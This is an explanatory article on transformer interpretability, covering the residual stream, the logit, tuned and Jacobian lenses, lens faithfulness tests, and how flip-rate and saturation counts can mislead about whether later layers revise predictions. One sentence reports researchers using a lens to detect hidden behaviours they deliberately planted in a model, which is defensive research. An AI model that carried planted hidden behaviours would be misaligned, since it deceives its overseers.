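# Whether later transformer layers revise earlier predictions, and how layer-deletion metrics can mislead

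## How a transformer builds a next-token prediction

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It does this in a series of layers, from 12 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 96 in GPT-3, and each layer adjusts the result of the one before. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, lets researchers read out a provisional prediction after each layer, and these predictions often differ from the final one. Researchers disagree about whether later layers correct early mistakes, merely strengthen a choice that earlier layers had already made, or only appear to do either because of how their effects are measured.

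### From text to probabilities

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 250,000 entries. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer adds its output to this vector, which carries the running total to the end of the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this running total.

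A layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads. Each head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, takes a weighted average of transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head at the last word might put most of its weight on "Colosseum" and so bring information about the landmark to the position where the model has to predict the next token. The feed-forward sublayer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common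 way to think of this as a lookup, in which each unit in the middle responds to some pattern in the vector and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to that response.

Write h(l) for the residual stream as it enters layer l, a(l) for the output of the attention sublayer and m(l) for the output of the feed-forward sublayer. The whole layer is then

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l).

Each sublayer normalises (rescales) its own copy of the stream before using it, so the stream itself changes only through the additions. Almost all recent models work this way. The original 2017 transformer instead normalised after each addition, and Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, consider it unclear whether that design can be viewed as building up a prediction gradually.

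After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Many experiments therefore track a logit margin, which is one candidate's logit minus another's.

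Because everything before the unembedding is a sum, the final score of "Rome" is also a sum if the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed. It has one term for each head, one for each feed-forward sublayer and one for the original token vector. A model with no layers would have only the token-vector term. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model could at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The layers have to supply anything that depends on earlier context.

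A layer can add the negative of what an earlier layer added, so a prediction built by addition need not build up steadily. Elhage and colleagues reported hints of such cancellation in some heads and feed-forward units, and suggested that these components free up space in the stream for other information. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the layers' contributions as accumulating "monotonically", but the update rule does not guarantee this.

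### The measures and the interventions

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, we take the logarithm of the ratio of each token's first probability to its second, then average those logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities as weights. The order of the distributions therefore matters. If an intact model gives two tokens 50% each and an altered model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.74 bits with the intact distribution first and 0.53 bits with the altered one first.

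Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A model that gave the correct next token a probability of one quarter every time would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. KL divergence compares an altered model's predictions with the original model's, while perplexity compares them with the text, so a change that fixes an error counts as damage under KL divergence and as an improvement under perplexity.

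Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used it to compare what a layer adds with the stream it adds to. They interpret a negative value as erasing, a positive value as strengthening existing material, and a value near zero as adding something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school mathematics problems, they found that much of the first half of the network mostly erased and that the second half mostly strengthened. The stream holds much besides the next-token prediction, so this is only loose evidence that early layers revise the prediction and later ones sharpen it. Csordás and colleagues also caution that when a layer both erases old material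 and adds new material, the measure shows only the erasing.

The other tools change the model and measure the effect. *Deletion* passes a layer's input on unchanged, so that h(l+1) = h(l). *Ablation* replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head, with something uninformative: zeros, its average over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. The choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector on every prompt and later layers depend on that constant. Replacing the head's output with zeros will harm the model's predictions, even though the head carried no information about the current prompt, while replacing it with its average will do almost no harm.

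*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a simple example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its feed-forward outputs. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one feed-forward output with its saved counterpart, and measure how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the patch changes only the information about which landmark it is, which ablation cannot do.

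Even so, a patch that changes nothing is weak evidence that the patched component does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components that can each produce the answer alone. Corrupting one doesn't change the output because the other is still intact, so someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Four meanings of "revise"

Saying that later layers revise a prediction can mean that they change the top-ranked token, raise the probability of the token already on top, or cancel part of what an earlier layer added. It can also mean that they compensate for damage caused by an experimenter deleting or altering something earlier in the model.

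A small example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. The prompt is again "The Colosseum is in", and the only competing tokens are Rome, Athens and Paris. Paris has a score of 0 throughout. The table shows the scores through the model's last three layers, A, B and C, and omits normalisation.

| Point in the model | Change to Rome's score | Rome | Athens | Probability of Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
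| Before layer A | | 2 | 3 | 26% |
| After layer A | +2 | 4 | 3 | 72% |
| After layer B | +2 | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| After layer C | −1 | 5 | 3 | 88% |

Layer A changes the top token from Athens to Rome by raising Rome's score. It cancels nothing, since Athens keeps its score. Layer B only increases Rome's lead. Layer C removes half of what B added, but Rome stays on top, so counting changed top tokens would miss this partial cancellation.

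Suppose we now delete layer B. If C still subtracted 1, Rome would finish on 3, level with Athens. But C computes its output from the stream, and with less support for Rome there, it might subtract nothing, leaving Rome on 4. The deletion would then lower Rome's final score by only one point, although B had contributed two. Researchers call such compensation self-repair. Here it comes from a layer that lowered the right answer's score in the undisturbed run, so the compensation doesn't show that C normally corrects mistakes.

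A revision may or may not be a correction. If layer A had changed the top token from Rome to Athens, it would have counted as the same amount of revision. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the predictions with the right answer.

### Two pictures of what depth does

Iterative inference is the view that all the layers work on one estimate, each moving it slightly closer to the answer. The idea comes from image recognition, where residual networks (ResNets) had introduced blocks that add their output to their input, as transformer layers do. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a ResNet with 54 such blocks to classify small images, then removed blocks one at a time. Removing a block barely changed performance, except for a modest loss at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In VGG, a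 conventional design where each layer replaces its input, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

Veit and colleagues explained the difference by counting paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so 54 blocks give 2 to the power 54 routes from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. On this account, a ResNet resembles an ensemble of many shallower networks. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argued that this did not explain how a block can keep working when its input has changed. They proposed that successive blocks refine estimates of the same features, and that a new kind of feature appears only where the network changes resolution. If so, the gap between an intermediate value and the final one should average zero, and its spread should shrink with depth.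 In a 50-layer ResNet tested on 5,000 images, the spread did shrink within each of the four groups of blocks. The average gap was close to zero in the first three groups, but intermediate values in the last group systematically underestimated the final ones.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Let L(h) be the loss, or prediction error, that would result from applying the network's final classifier to the vector h, and let F(j) be what block j adds. If the additions are small, then

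L(h at the end) ≈ L(h at block i) + the sum over later blocks j of F(j) · ∂L/∂h(j).

The gradient ∂L/∂h(j) points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours blocks whose additions point the other way. Each block then acts roughly like one step of gradient descent, but on the representation of a single image instead of the network's weights. The measured cosine similarity between additions and gradients was negative in all blocks, most clearly in the higher ones.

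The argument requires each block to make only a small addition, but in two of the four networks in the same experiments, the earliest blocks added up to twice the length of the vector they received. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that early blocks build new representations and later blocks refine them. Over the last five blocks, the network corrected many borderline images, while the loss on images it already had right got worse. An image counted as borderline if a shift of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. Running the last block 20 extra times, with its output scaled down, raised accuracy on borderline test images from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, so the gain was about five images. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends this experiment to language models by applying a range of layers repeatedly to the same state.

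*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) applied the gradient test to a transformer, Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the cosine similarity was negative at least 95% of the time. The values were tiny, never beyond 0.05 in size, but far larger than chance would produce between vectors with over eight million entries. This is good evidence that each layer tends to lower the loss, but poor evidence about individual predictions, because each vector covers a whole sequence of 2,048 tokens. A layer could make hundreds of the predictions in a sequence worse and still get a negative value. The loss can also fall without any top token changing.

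Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that layers at different depths do different jobs, in four stages that run from assembling words out of fragments to sharpening the final distribution. They see a tension between iterative inference and the evidence for components with specialised roles, whereas *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) calls the two hypotheses "non-competing". The ResNet results favour the view that they are compatible, since they contain both a building phase and a refining phase. The stages may also lack sharp boundaries, as *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) treats early, middle and late regimes as coarse summaries of components that change at different times.

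The two pictures differ on the middle layers. If every layer refines the same estimate, then a middle layer already holds a rough version of the answer, and a wrong token read out there is an error for later layers to fix. If the middle layers are still building features, as Lad and colleagues suggest, the stream at that point may hold a lot of information about the Colosseum but no answer yet. A wrong token read out there would then be an artefact of reading out a prediction too early, and its later disappearance would not be a correction.

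## Reading the prediction at an intermediate layer

Researchers read a provisional prediction by applying the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network, sometimes after adjusting the stream. This kind of readout is called a lens. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens can return different tokens for the same layer of the same model, because each is based on a different assumption about the layers it skips.

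### The logit lens

*interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens. We run the model on a text as usual and save the residual stream h(l) at the position of interest. We then apply the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix U and the softmax, as if h(l) had come out of the last layer. If F(k) is everything that layer k adds to the stream, then

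final scores = U · norm( h(l) + F(l) + F(l+1) + … + F(last) )

logit lens scores = U · norm( h(l) ).

The lens sets every later update to zero, so its output is what the model would predict if we deleted all the remaining layers.

nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the later ones came steadily closer to the final output. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and the model later settled on "oregressive", which was right. After "model with 175", the lens returned "million" before the model settled on a comma, but the actual text continued with "billion". Only the first of these changes was a correction.

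In another test, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice in the text. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low under the lens until the very last layers. We can't tell from the lens whether the model retrieved the word late or had already represented it in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode.

The architecture does not force the middle layers to use a form that the unembedding can decode. nostalgebraist imagines a model in which each layer first rotates the stream in some arbitrary way. This model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, but the lens would return nonsense. Real transformers are less likely to do this, for two reasons. Each layer adds to its input, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and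 some models follow them much less closely than GPT-2.

### Drift, bias and echoes of the input

Belrose and colleagues measured how much the coordinates change across layers in Pythia 12B. For each layer, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the stream vary together across many texts. The farther apart two layers were, the less alike their matrices were, even after they removed two outlier entries that had dominated the comparison. This change across layers is called representational drift. The last layer often differed sharply from the layers before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because the unembedding is fitted to the last layer's format.

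Treating the missing updates as zero can also bias the readout. If the later layers add much the same vector on every prompt, leaving it out shifts every readout towards some tokens and away from others, which is also a problem with zero ablation. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary token over a whole dataset, once under the lens and once in the final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure gave only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, despite their very different sizes.

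A bias this large can create apparent revisions. If the lens assigns commas too little probability at layer 20, their probability will rise in the later layers for almost every text. An observer could predict that rise without reading the text, so it can't be a response to anything in the text.

On some models, the readout is hardly a prediction. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often just the input token. For example, the lens would return "in" after "The Colosseum is in". When a later layer replaces it with a real continuation, the change is included in a count of revised top tokens, although the model probably never predicted a second "in". In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a version that kept the model's last layer.

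### The tuned lens and the opposite risk

The tuned lens corrects for drift and bias by adding a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l) for each layer:

tuned lens scores = U · norm( A(l) h(l) + b(l) ).

The vector b(l) replaces the missing updates with a learned constant instead of zero, and the matrix A(l) converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training starts from the plain logit lens and adjusts only A(l) and b(l), not the model, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. They trained the lens to match the model's output rather than the true next token, so that training would not push it to learn information the model hasn't learned.

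The tuned lens had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens across the models tested. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too, though it performed somewhat worse there. The drop in performance was larger between layers whose covariance matrices differed more (a rank correlation of −0.78 between the drop and the similarity of the matrices), which suggests that the maps do correct for drift.

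But the tuned lens gives the best guess at the final output that a linear map can extract from the current state, and it may return an answer before the model has worked it out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify the planet Mars on the way to the answer "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the way through the network on. The logit lens returned meaningless fragments until 58%, and then "Mars" followed by "red". Their explanation is that early layers already contain signs of what kind of token the answer will be, and the tuned lens returns the most likely token of that kind. If so, "red" at 38% doesn't mean that the model had worked out the answer by then.

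In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's trained matrices had almost no effect. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vector b(l), the tuned lens gave nearly the same readouts as the logit lens. Nearly all of its advantage at those depths therefore came from b(l), which is the same for every prompt. Such a constant can improve predictions on average, for example by making common tokens more likely, but it carries no information about the specific prompt.

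Training a lens can also hide the effect a researcher is looking for. Suppose a model's last few layers always lower the score of "the" by 3 points. The logit lens would show this drop on every prompt, but a tuned lens could absorb the 3 points into b(l) and show no change. This is one reason the two lenses can give opposite results for the early layers. A researcher who used only the tuned lens might conclude that late layers never suppress anything, but the logit lens alone can't separate real suppression from bias.

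### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third lens, which estimates from the model itself what the later layers do. Imagine changing one entry of the residual stream at layer l by a tiny amount and letting the model run on. The final residual stream changes slightly at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. A table of these sensitivities, with one number for each pair of an entry at layer l and an entry at the end, is called a Jacobian. It varies from prompt to prompt, so they averaged it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and over each position t and every position t′ from t onwards:

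J(l) = average of ∂h(last, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Jacobian lens scores = U · norm( J(l) h(l) ).

If J(l) left the state unchanged, this would be the logit lens. J(l) instead replaces the later layers with their average first-order effect, meaning the effect of very small changes to the state. Because the average includes later positions, the lens indicates which words a state like this tends to make the model say, whether as the next token or further on.

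On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". "Mars" was a step towards the answer, and no later layer had to correct it. If we assumed that each layer holds a draft of the next token, we would wrongly count the change from "Mars" to "red" as a revision.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts made sense from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. They were mostly noise in the first third, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails there. In an experiment that didn't rely on the lens, they blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and followed the stream through the layers. In the early layers, the stream tracked the proportions of the blend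 fairly smoothly, but from about 38% it jumped to one country or the other. Something in the model therefore changes at that depth, although the earlier layers could still hold content it could put into words.

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted the lens to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. They found that the Jacobians of different prompts are similar near the output, but across tens of layers they point in different directions and mostly cancel out when averaged. With 39 layers still to go, the lens's top token matched the model's final one only 2% of the time. Even so, on a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens recovered "Italy", which did not appear in the prompt. Wang and Reid conclude that agreement with the final output does not show whether the lens is usable at such distances.

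### Testing whether a lens is faithful

A lens is faithful if it relies on the same information as the model's later layers, and if changing that information affects the lens and the model in the same way. Accurate readouts don't show that a lens is faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A lens may decode them anyway. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the state and see how the output changes.

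Belrose and colleagues ran two such tests on the tuned lens. In the first, they searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed each direction from the model's own state by replacing its value with the average over many texts. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model (rank correlation 0.89), and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

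The second test compared how the lens's prediction and the model's prediction changed after the same intervention. The researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced their values with values from another text. The two predictions changed in more similar ways at later layers, and at every layer the similarity was somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

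These results are good evidence that the tuned lens uses real features of the model, but the lens could still output a prediction before the model has computed it. Suppose the stream contains "Mars" and the lens has learned to turn that directly into "red". Removing "Mars" would then change the lens's answer and the model's answer in the same way, so the lens would pass both tests even though it showed "red" at a layer where the model hadn't yet computed it.

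Gurnee and colleagues tested the intermediate steps by taking each lens's direction for a step, such as "Mars", and removing it from the stream. On questions that needed several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. This comparison somewhat favours the Jacobian lens, because they built it from effects on the output. In a second, more convincing experiment, they swapped the direction for one intermediate concept with the direction for another and checked whether the model gave the answer that followed from the new concept. It did so substantially more often with the Jacobian lens's directions, in models of three sizes.

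Activation patching is a simpler check that doesn't depend on any lens's directions. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) use it on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. From the layer-20 state at the word "Tower", the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that state into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so the state was enough to produce "Paris" even though the lens had ranked "France" higher.

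### A failed replication on GPT-2

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The experimenter fitted the lens on 30 passages, then compared how highly it and the logit lens ranked the token the model finally chose on 60 new prompts. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. It typically ranked the chosen token in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's typical rank stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did better at only one of 23 layers, where the two were nearly tied. Fitting on 150 passages didn't help. Leaving out the first positions of each passage improved the early ranks up to twentyfold, but the Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

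A programming error is an unlikely explanation. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when J(l) was set to the identity, and the computed sensitivities matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million.

The GPT-2 test didn't look for intermediate concepts, so it is weak evidence about the main claim for the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that this lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next token through most of the network, while the tuned lens was the best at every depth. But when they looked for known intermediate concepts on six sets of prompts, the Jacobian lens came first on all six and the tuned lens came last. Another limitation of the test is that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

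Its finding that the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five positions ahead is harder to dismiss, because the lens's average explicitly includes effects on later positions. The lens may work less well on small models, but *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, gives a counterexample from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. On a French prompt asking which season follows summer, the Jacobian lens ranked "season" and "summer" about first or second in the middle layers, while the logit lens ranked them around 1,000 or lower. This is only one prompt, so the effect of model size remains open.

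The GPT-2 experiments also produced a misleadingly good result. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J(l), the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often right, so a lens can score well on rank without extracting anything from the prompt.

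### Later refinements

Gurnee and colleagues tried several versions of their lens, such as holding the attention weights fixed or counting only effects on the current position, and got broadly similar results. The current-position version is the most similar to the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a more substantial change, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens. This lens sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight averages using positive or negative weights. It also computes the Jacobians in a way that reduces noise. Reading a state still takes only one matrix per layer.

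The weights come from training on tasks with a known intermediate step, such as identifying the heart before giving its number of chambers. This makes the J++-lens better at showing such steps, but it brings back a risk like that of the tuned lens, because a lens rewarded for showing intermediate steps may show them too readily. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J++-lens to look for hidden behaviours they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B. The lens improved on the logit lens in all 12 of their settings when they decoded changes in the model's weights, but gave mixed results on changes in the model's internal states.

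### Choosing a lens

The table compares the three lenses in practice. The depths are percentages of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may differ in other models.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of setting up | None | Under an hour on eight A40 GPUs, according to Belrose and colleagues | About three hours for Qwen3.6-27B on at most three B200 GPUs, according to Wang and Reid |
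| Text needed | None | About 66 million tokens | About 128,000 tokens, though ten passages already gave useful results |
| Where it is reliable | From about 62%, and throughout much of GPT-2 | Closest to the final output at every depth, but its advantage in the first third is the same constant for every prompt | About 38% to 92% |
| What it cannot show | Whether a change comes from the model or from drift and bias | When the model reached an answer, or corrections that late layers make on every prompt | A layer's draft of the next token, or a concept with no single-token name |

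The logit lens and the tuned lens are the natural pair for studying whether later layers change the predicted next token. A change that appears only under the logit lens may be drift, bias or a correction the model makes on every prompt. Deleting or patching the layers involved can help distinguish these. A change that appears under both lenses is more likely to depend on the particular text. The Jacobian lens is useful for checking whether the earlier token was a discarded answer or, like "Mars", an intermediate step toward the final one.

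## Counting how often predictions change with depth

Applying a lens after every layer gives a sequence of top tokens, and researchers can count how often the top token changes before the end of the network. High counts are the main evidence that later layers revise earlier predictions. These counts are hard to interpret because a lens always returns some top token, even when the state contains almost no information about the next token.

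### The measures

The table shows an invented example, the three highest-ranked tokens after each layer of an eight-layer model on the prompt "The Colosseum is in".

| After layer | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | a | Italy |
| 2 | the | Italy | a |
| 3 | Athens | Rome | Italy |
| 4 | Rome | Athens | Italy |
| 5 | Athens | Rome | Italy |
| 6 | Rome | Athens | Italy |
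| 7 | Rome | Italy | Milan |
| 8 (final) | Rome | Italy | Athens |

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) define the *decision flip rate* at a layer as the share of predictions whose top token there differs from the model's final top token. This prompt counts as a flip at layers 1, 2, 3 and 5, but not at layer 4, where Rome is briefly the top token. The top token changes four times in this example, but the flip rate doesn't count those changes because it compares each layer only with the last one.

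Gupta and colleagues also record when the final token reaches a given rank. If r(l) is the rank of the final token after layer l, then

first crossing of rank k = the smallest l with r(l) ≤ k

last crossing of rank k = the smallest l with r(m) ≤ k for every m from l onwards.

Rome first reaches rank 1 at layer 4, falls below it at layer 5, and stays at rank 1 from layer 6 onward. Its first crossing of rank 1 is therefore at layer 4 and its last is at layer 6. For rank 2, both crossings are at layer 3.

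*Saturation* is the point after which the top token no longer changes. In the example this is layer 6, the same layer as the last crossing of rank 1. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to lower places. The k-th saturation layer is the first layer from which the same token holds place k until the end. Italy holds second place from layer 7. Third place changes again at the last layer, so it never saturates.

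### When top tokens stop changing

Lioubashevski and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on about 60,000 tokens of news text. In one example, "toy" took first place for good at layer 44, "ball" took second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" took third place at layer 46. The top five places tended to settle in this order, from first to fifth. But the researchers counted only positions where first place had settled by 85% of the way through the network, so that enough layers remained for the lower places to settle. The results therefore leave out positions where the top token changed in the last 15% of layers, as it did in the "toy" example.

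They propose that the model settles each place in turn, as a separate task. However, they found the same order, up to fourth place, in a GPT-2 XL with random weights, which had learned no tasks. A simpler explanation is that among tens of thousands of scores, the gaps between neighbours are usually widest at the top, so small updates reorder the lower places more easily. If so, the order of saturation reflects how the scores are spaced and is little evidence of how the model reaches a decision.

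They also found that when GPT-2 XL's top prediction was wrong, the second-placed token was right 32% of the time if it had settled in second place at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it reached second place only in the last layer. The lower accuracy of late changes may be because they occur at positions that are harder to predict.

Newer models often settle on a prediction late. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured saturation with the logit lens in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and it exceeded half in five of the six models. Some of this range may come from differences in the text, since each model was continuing its own output. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B fell into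 a loop that used only 45 distinct tokens. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which could explain why Llama's tokens settled earliest.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) links late settling to correct answers. It compares each layer's whole distribution with the final one, rather than only the top token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 to 1 bit. A token settles at the first layer where this divergence is 0.5 or below, and still counts as settled if its distribution later moves away again.

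Chen and colleagues tested eight variants of reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. Responses in which more tokens settled in roughly the last 15% of the layers tended to be right more often. The correlation averaged 0.69 and was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and problem set. Each correlation rests on only five points, because they sorted the responses into five groups and averaged within each. Averaging like this usually makes a relationship look tighter than it is for individual responses. The correlation was weaker in one of the models when they lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. It also doesn't show that late changes turned wrong answers into right ones, since good responses may just contain more calculation, and calculated tokens may settle late.

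### Guess, then refine

Gupta and colleagues used tuned lenses to follow predictions through the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut passages of English Wikipedia at random points, had the models predict the next token, and sorted the top token at each layer by how common it is in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens, which include "the", make up about a quarter of the text.

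In Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten tokens was the top prediction after the first layer more than 75% of the time, but they made up about 33% of the final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common were the top prediction for about 10% of the prompts in early layers, and that share was several times as large at the end. The pattern was similar in the other three models.

Later layers replaced most of the early top tokens. The final token was different about 80% of the time when the top token after the first layer was one of the ten most common, and almost every time when it was outside the hundred most common. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". On their account, early layers have gathered little context and so predict tokens that are common in general, and later layers replace these guesses as they gather more context.

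### What an uninformed lens returns

There is another way to get the same numbers. Suppose a lens receives no information about the prompt and has to return the same distribution q every time. Write p(x) for the model's final distribution on prompt x, and p̄ for the average of these distributions over all prompts. The quantity that tuned-lens training minimises then splits into two parts:

average of KL(p(x) ‖ q) = average of KL(p(x) ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q).

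Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p̄. The best uninformed lens therefore returns the average next-token distribution, whose top token is always a common one.

A lens with some information can do the same. Suppose the model's final distribution on each of three prompts gives "the" 30% and one city 60%, and the city is Rome, Paris or Athens, depending on the prompt. If the lens can't distinguish the prompts from the early states, its best prediction is the average of the three distributions, which gives "the" 30% and each city 20%. The lens then ranks "the" first on all three prompts, while the final distribution ranks a city first, so all three count as flips. This happens because the lens averages over possibilities. The model may not have predicted "the" at any layer, so there may have been no earlier guess for later layers to revise.

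The 80% flip rate fits this explanation too. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens together make up about 33% of final predictions, so a lens that returned the same one of them on every prompt would disagree with the final prediction at least 67% of the time.

The early states do carry some information about the prompt, however. A lens with no such information would return the same token on every prompt, but up to a quarter of Pythia's first-layer top tokens fell outside the ten most common. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), a tuned lens on a 12-layer model gave the true next token 3.5% of the time before the first layer, 9.0% after it and 39.0% at the end. Gupta and colleagues report that "the" makes up 4% to 5% of their own corpus, so 3.5% is about what a constant guess would achieve, while 9.0% requires some information about the prompt.

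Much of that information may come from the current token alone. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes small sets of weights, concentrated in the first feed-forward sublayer, that predict the next token from the current one. After "in", for example, they would often predict "the". These subnetworks occur in models of up to a billion parameters, and removing them seriously damages the model even when they make up less than 0.2% of its weights. Their predictions are closer to what Gupta and colleagues mean by a guess, since the model itself computes them, but they depend on the current word as well as on overall frequency.

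The logit lens gives the opposite result at the same depths. When Gupta and colleagues applied it to their models, most early top tokens came from outside the thousand most common. They attribute this to the logit lens failing on early layers, because an arbitrary token is usually a rare one. This explanation is probably right, but if neither lens gives the model's own early prediction, a high flip rate under either one is weak evidence that the model revised its prediction.

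### Two checks on the tuned lens

Gupta and colleagues ran two controls for the possibility that the tuned lens favours common tokens. In one, they averaged the probability that the lens gave each vocabulary token over many prompts, and compared these averages with those from the model's final output. They matched closely at the layers shown for Pythia-6.9B, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. This rules out a lens that adds extra probability to common tokens, but not an uninformed lens that always returns the average distribution, because that lens would match perfectly. In the example with three cities, the lens and the model both give "the" an average probability of 30%, even though "the" is always the lens's top token and is never the model's.

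For the other control, they cut the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, which is good evidence that its heavy weight in training is not the only reason it is so often the top token. But the other nine of the ten most common tokens kept their full weight, and the adjustments that raise their scores may also raise the score of "the" if the unembedding represents common tokens in similar ways.

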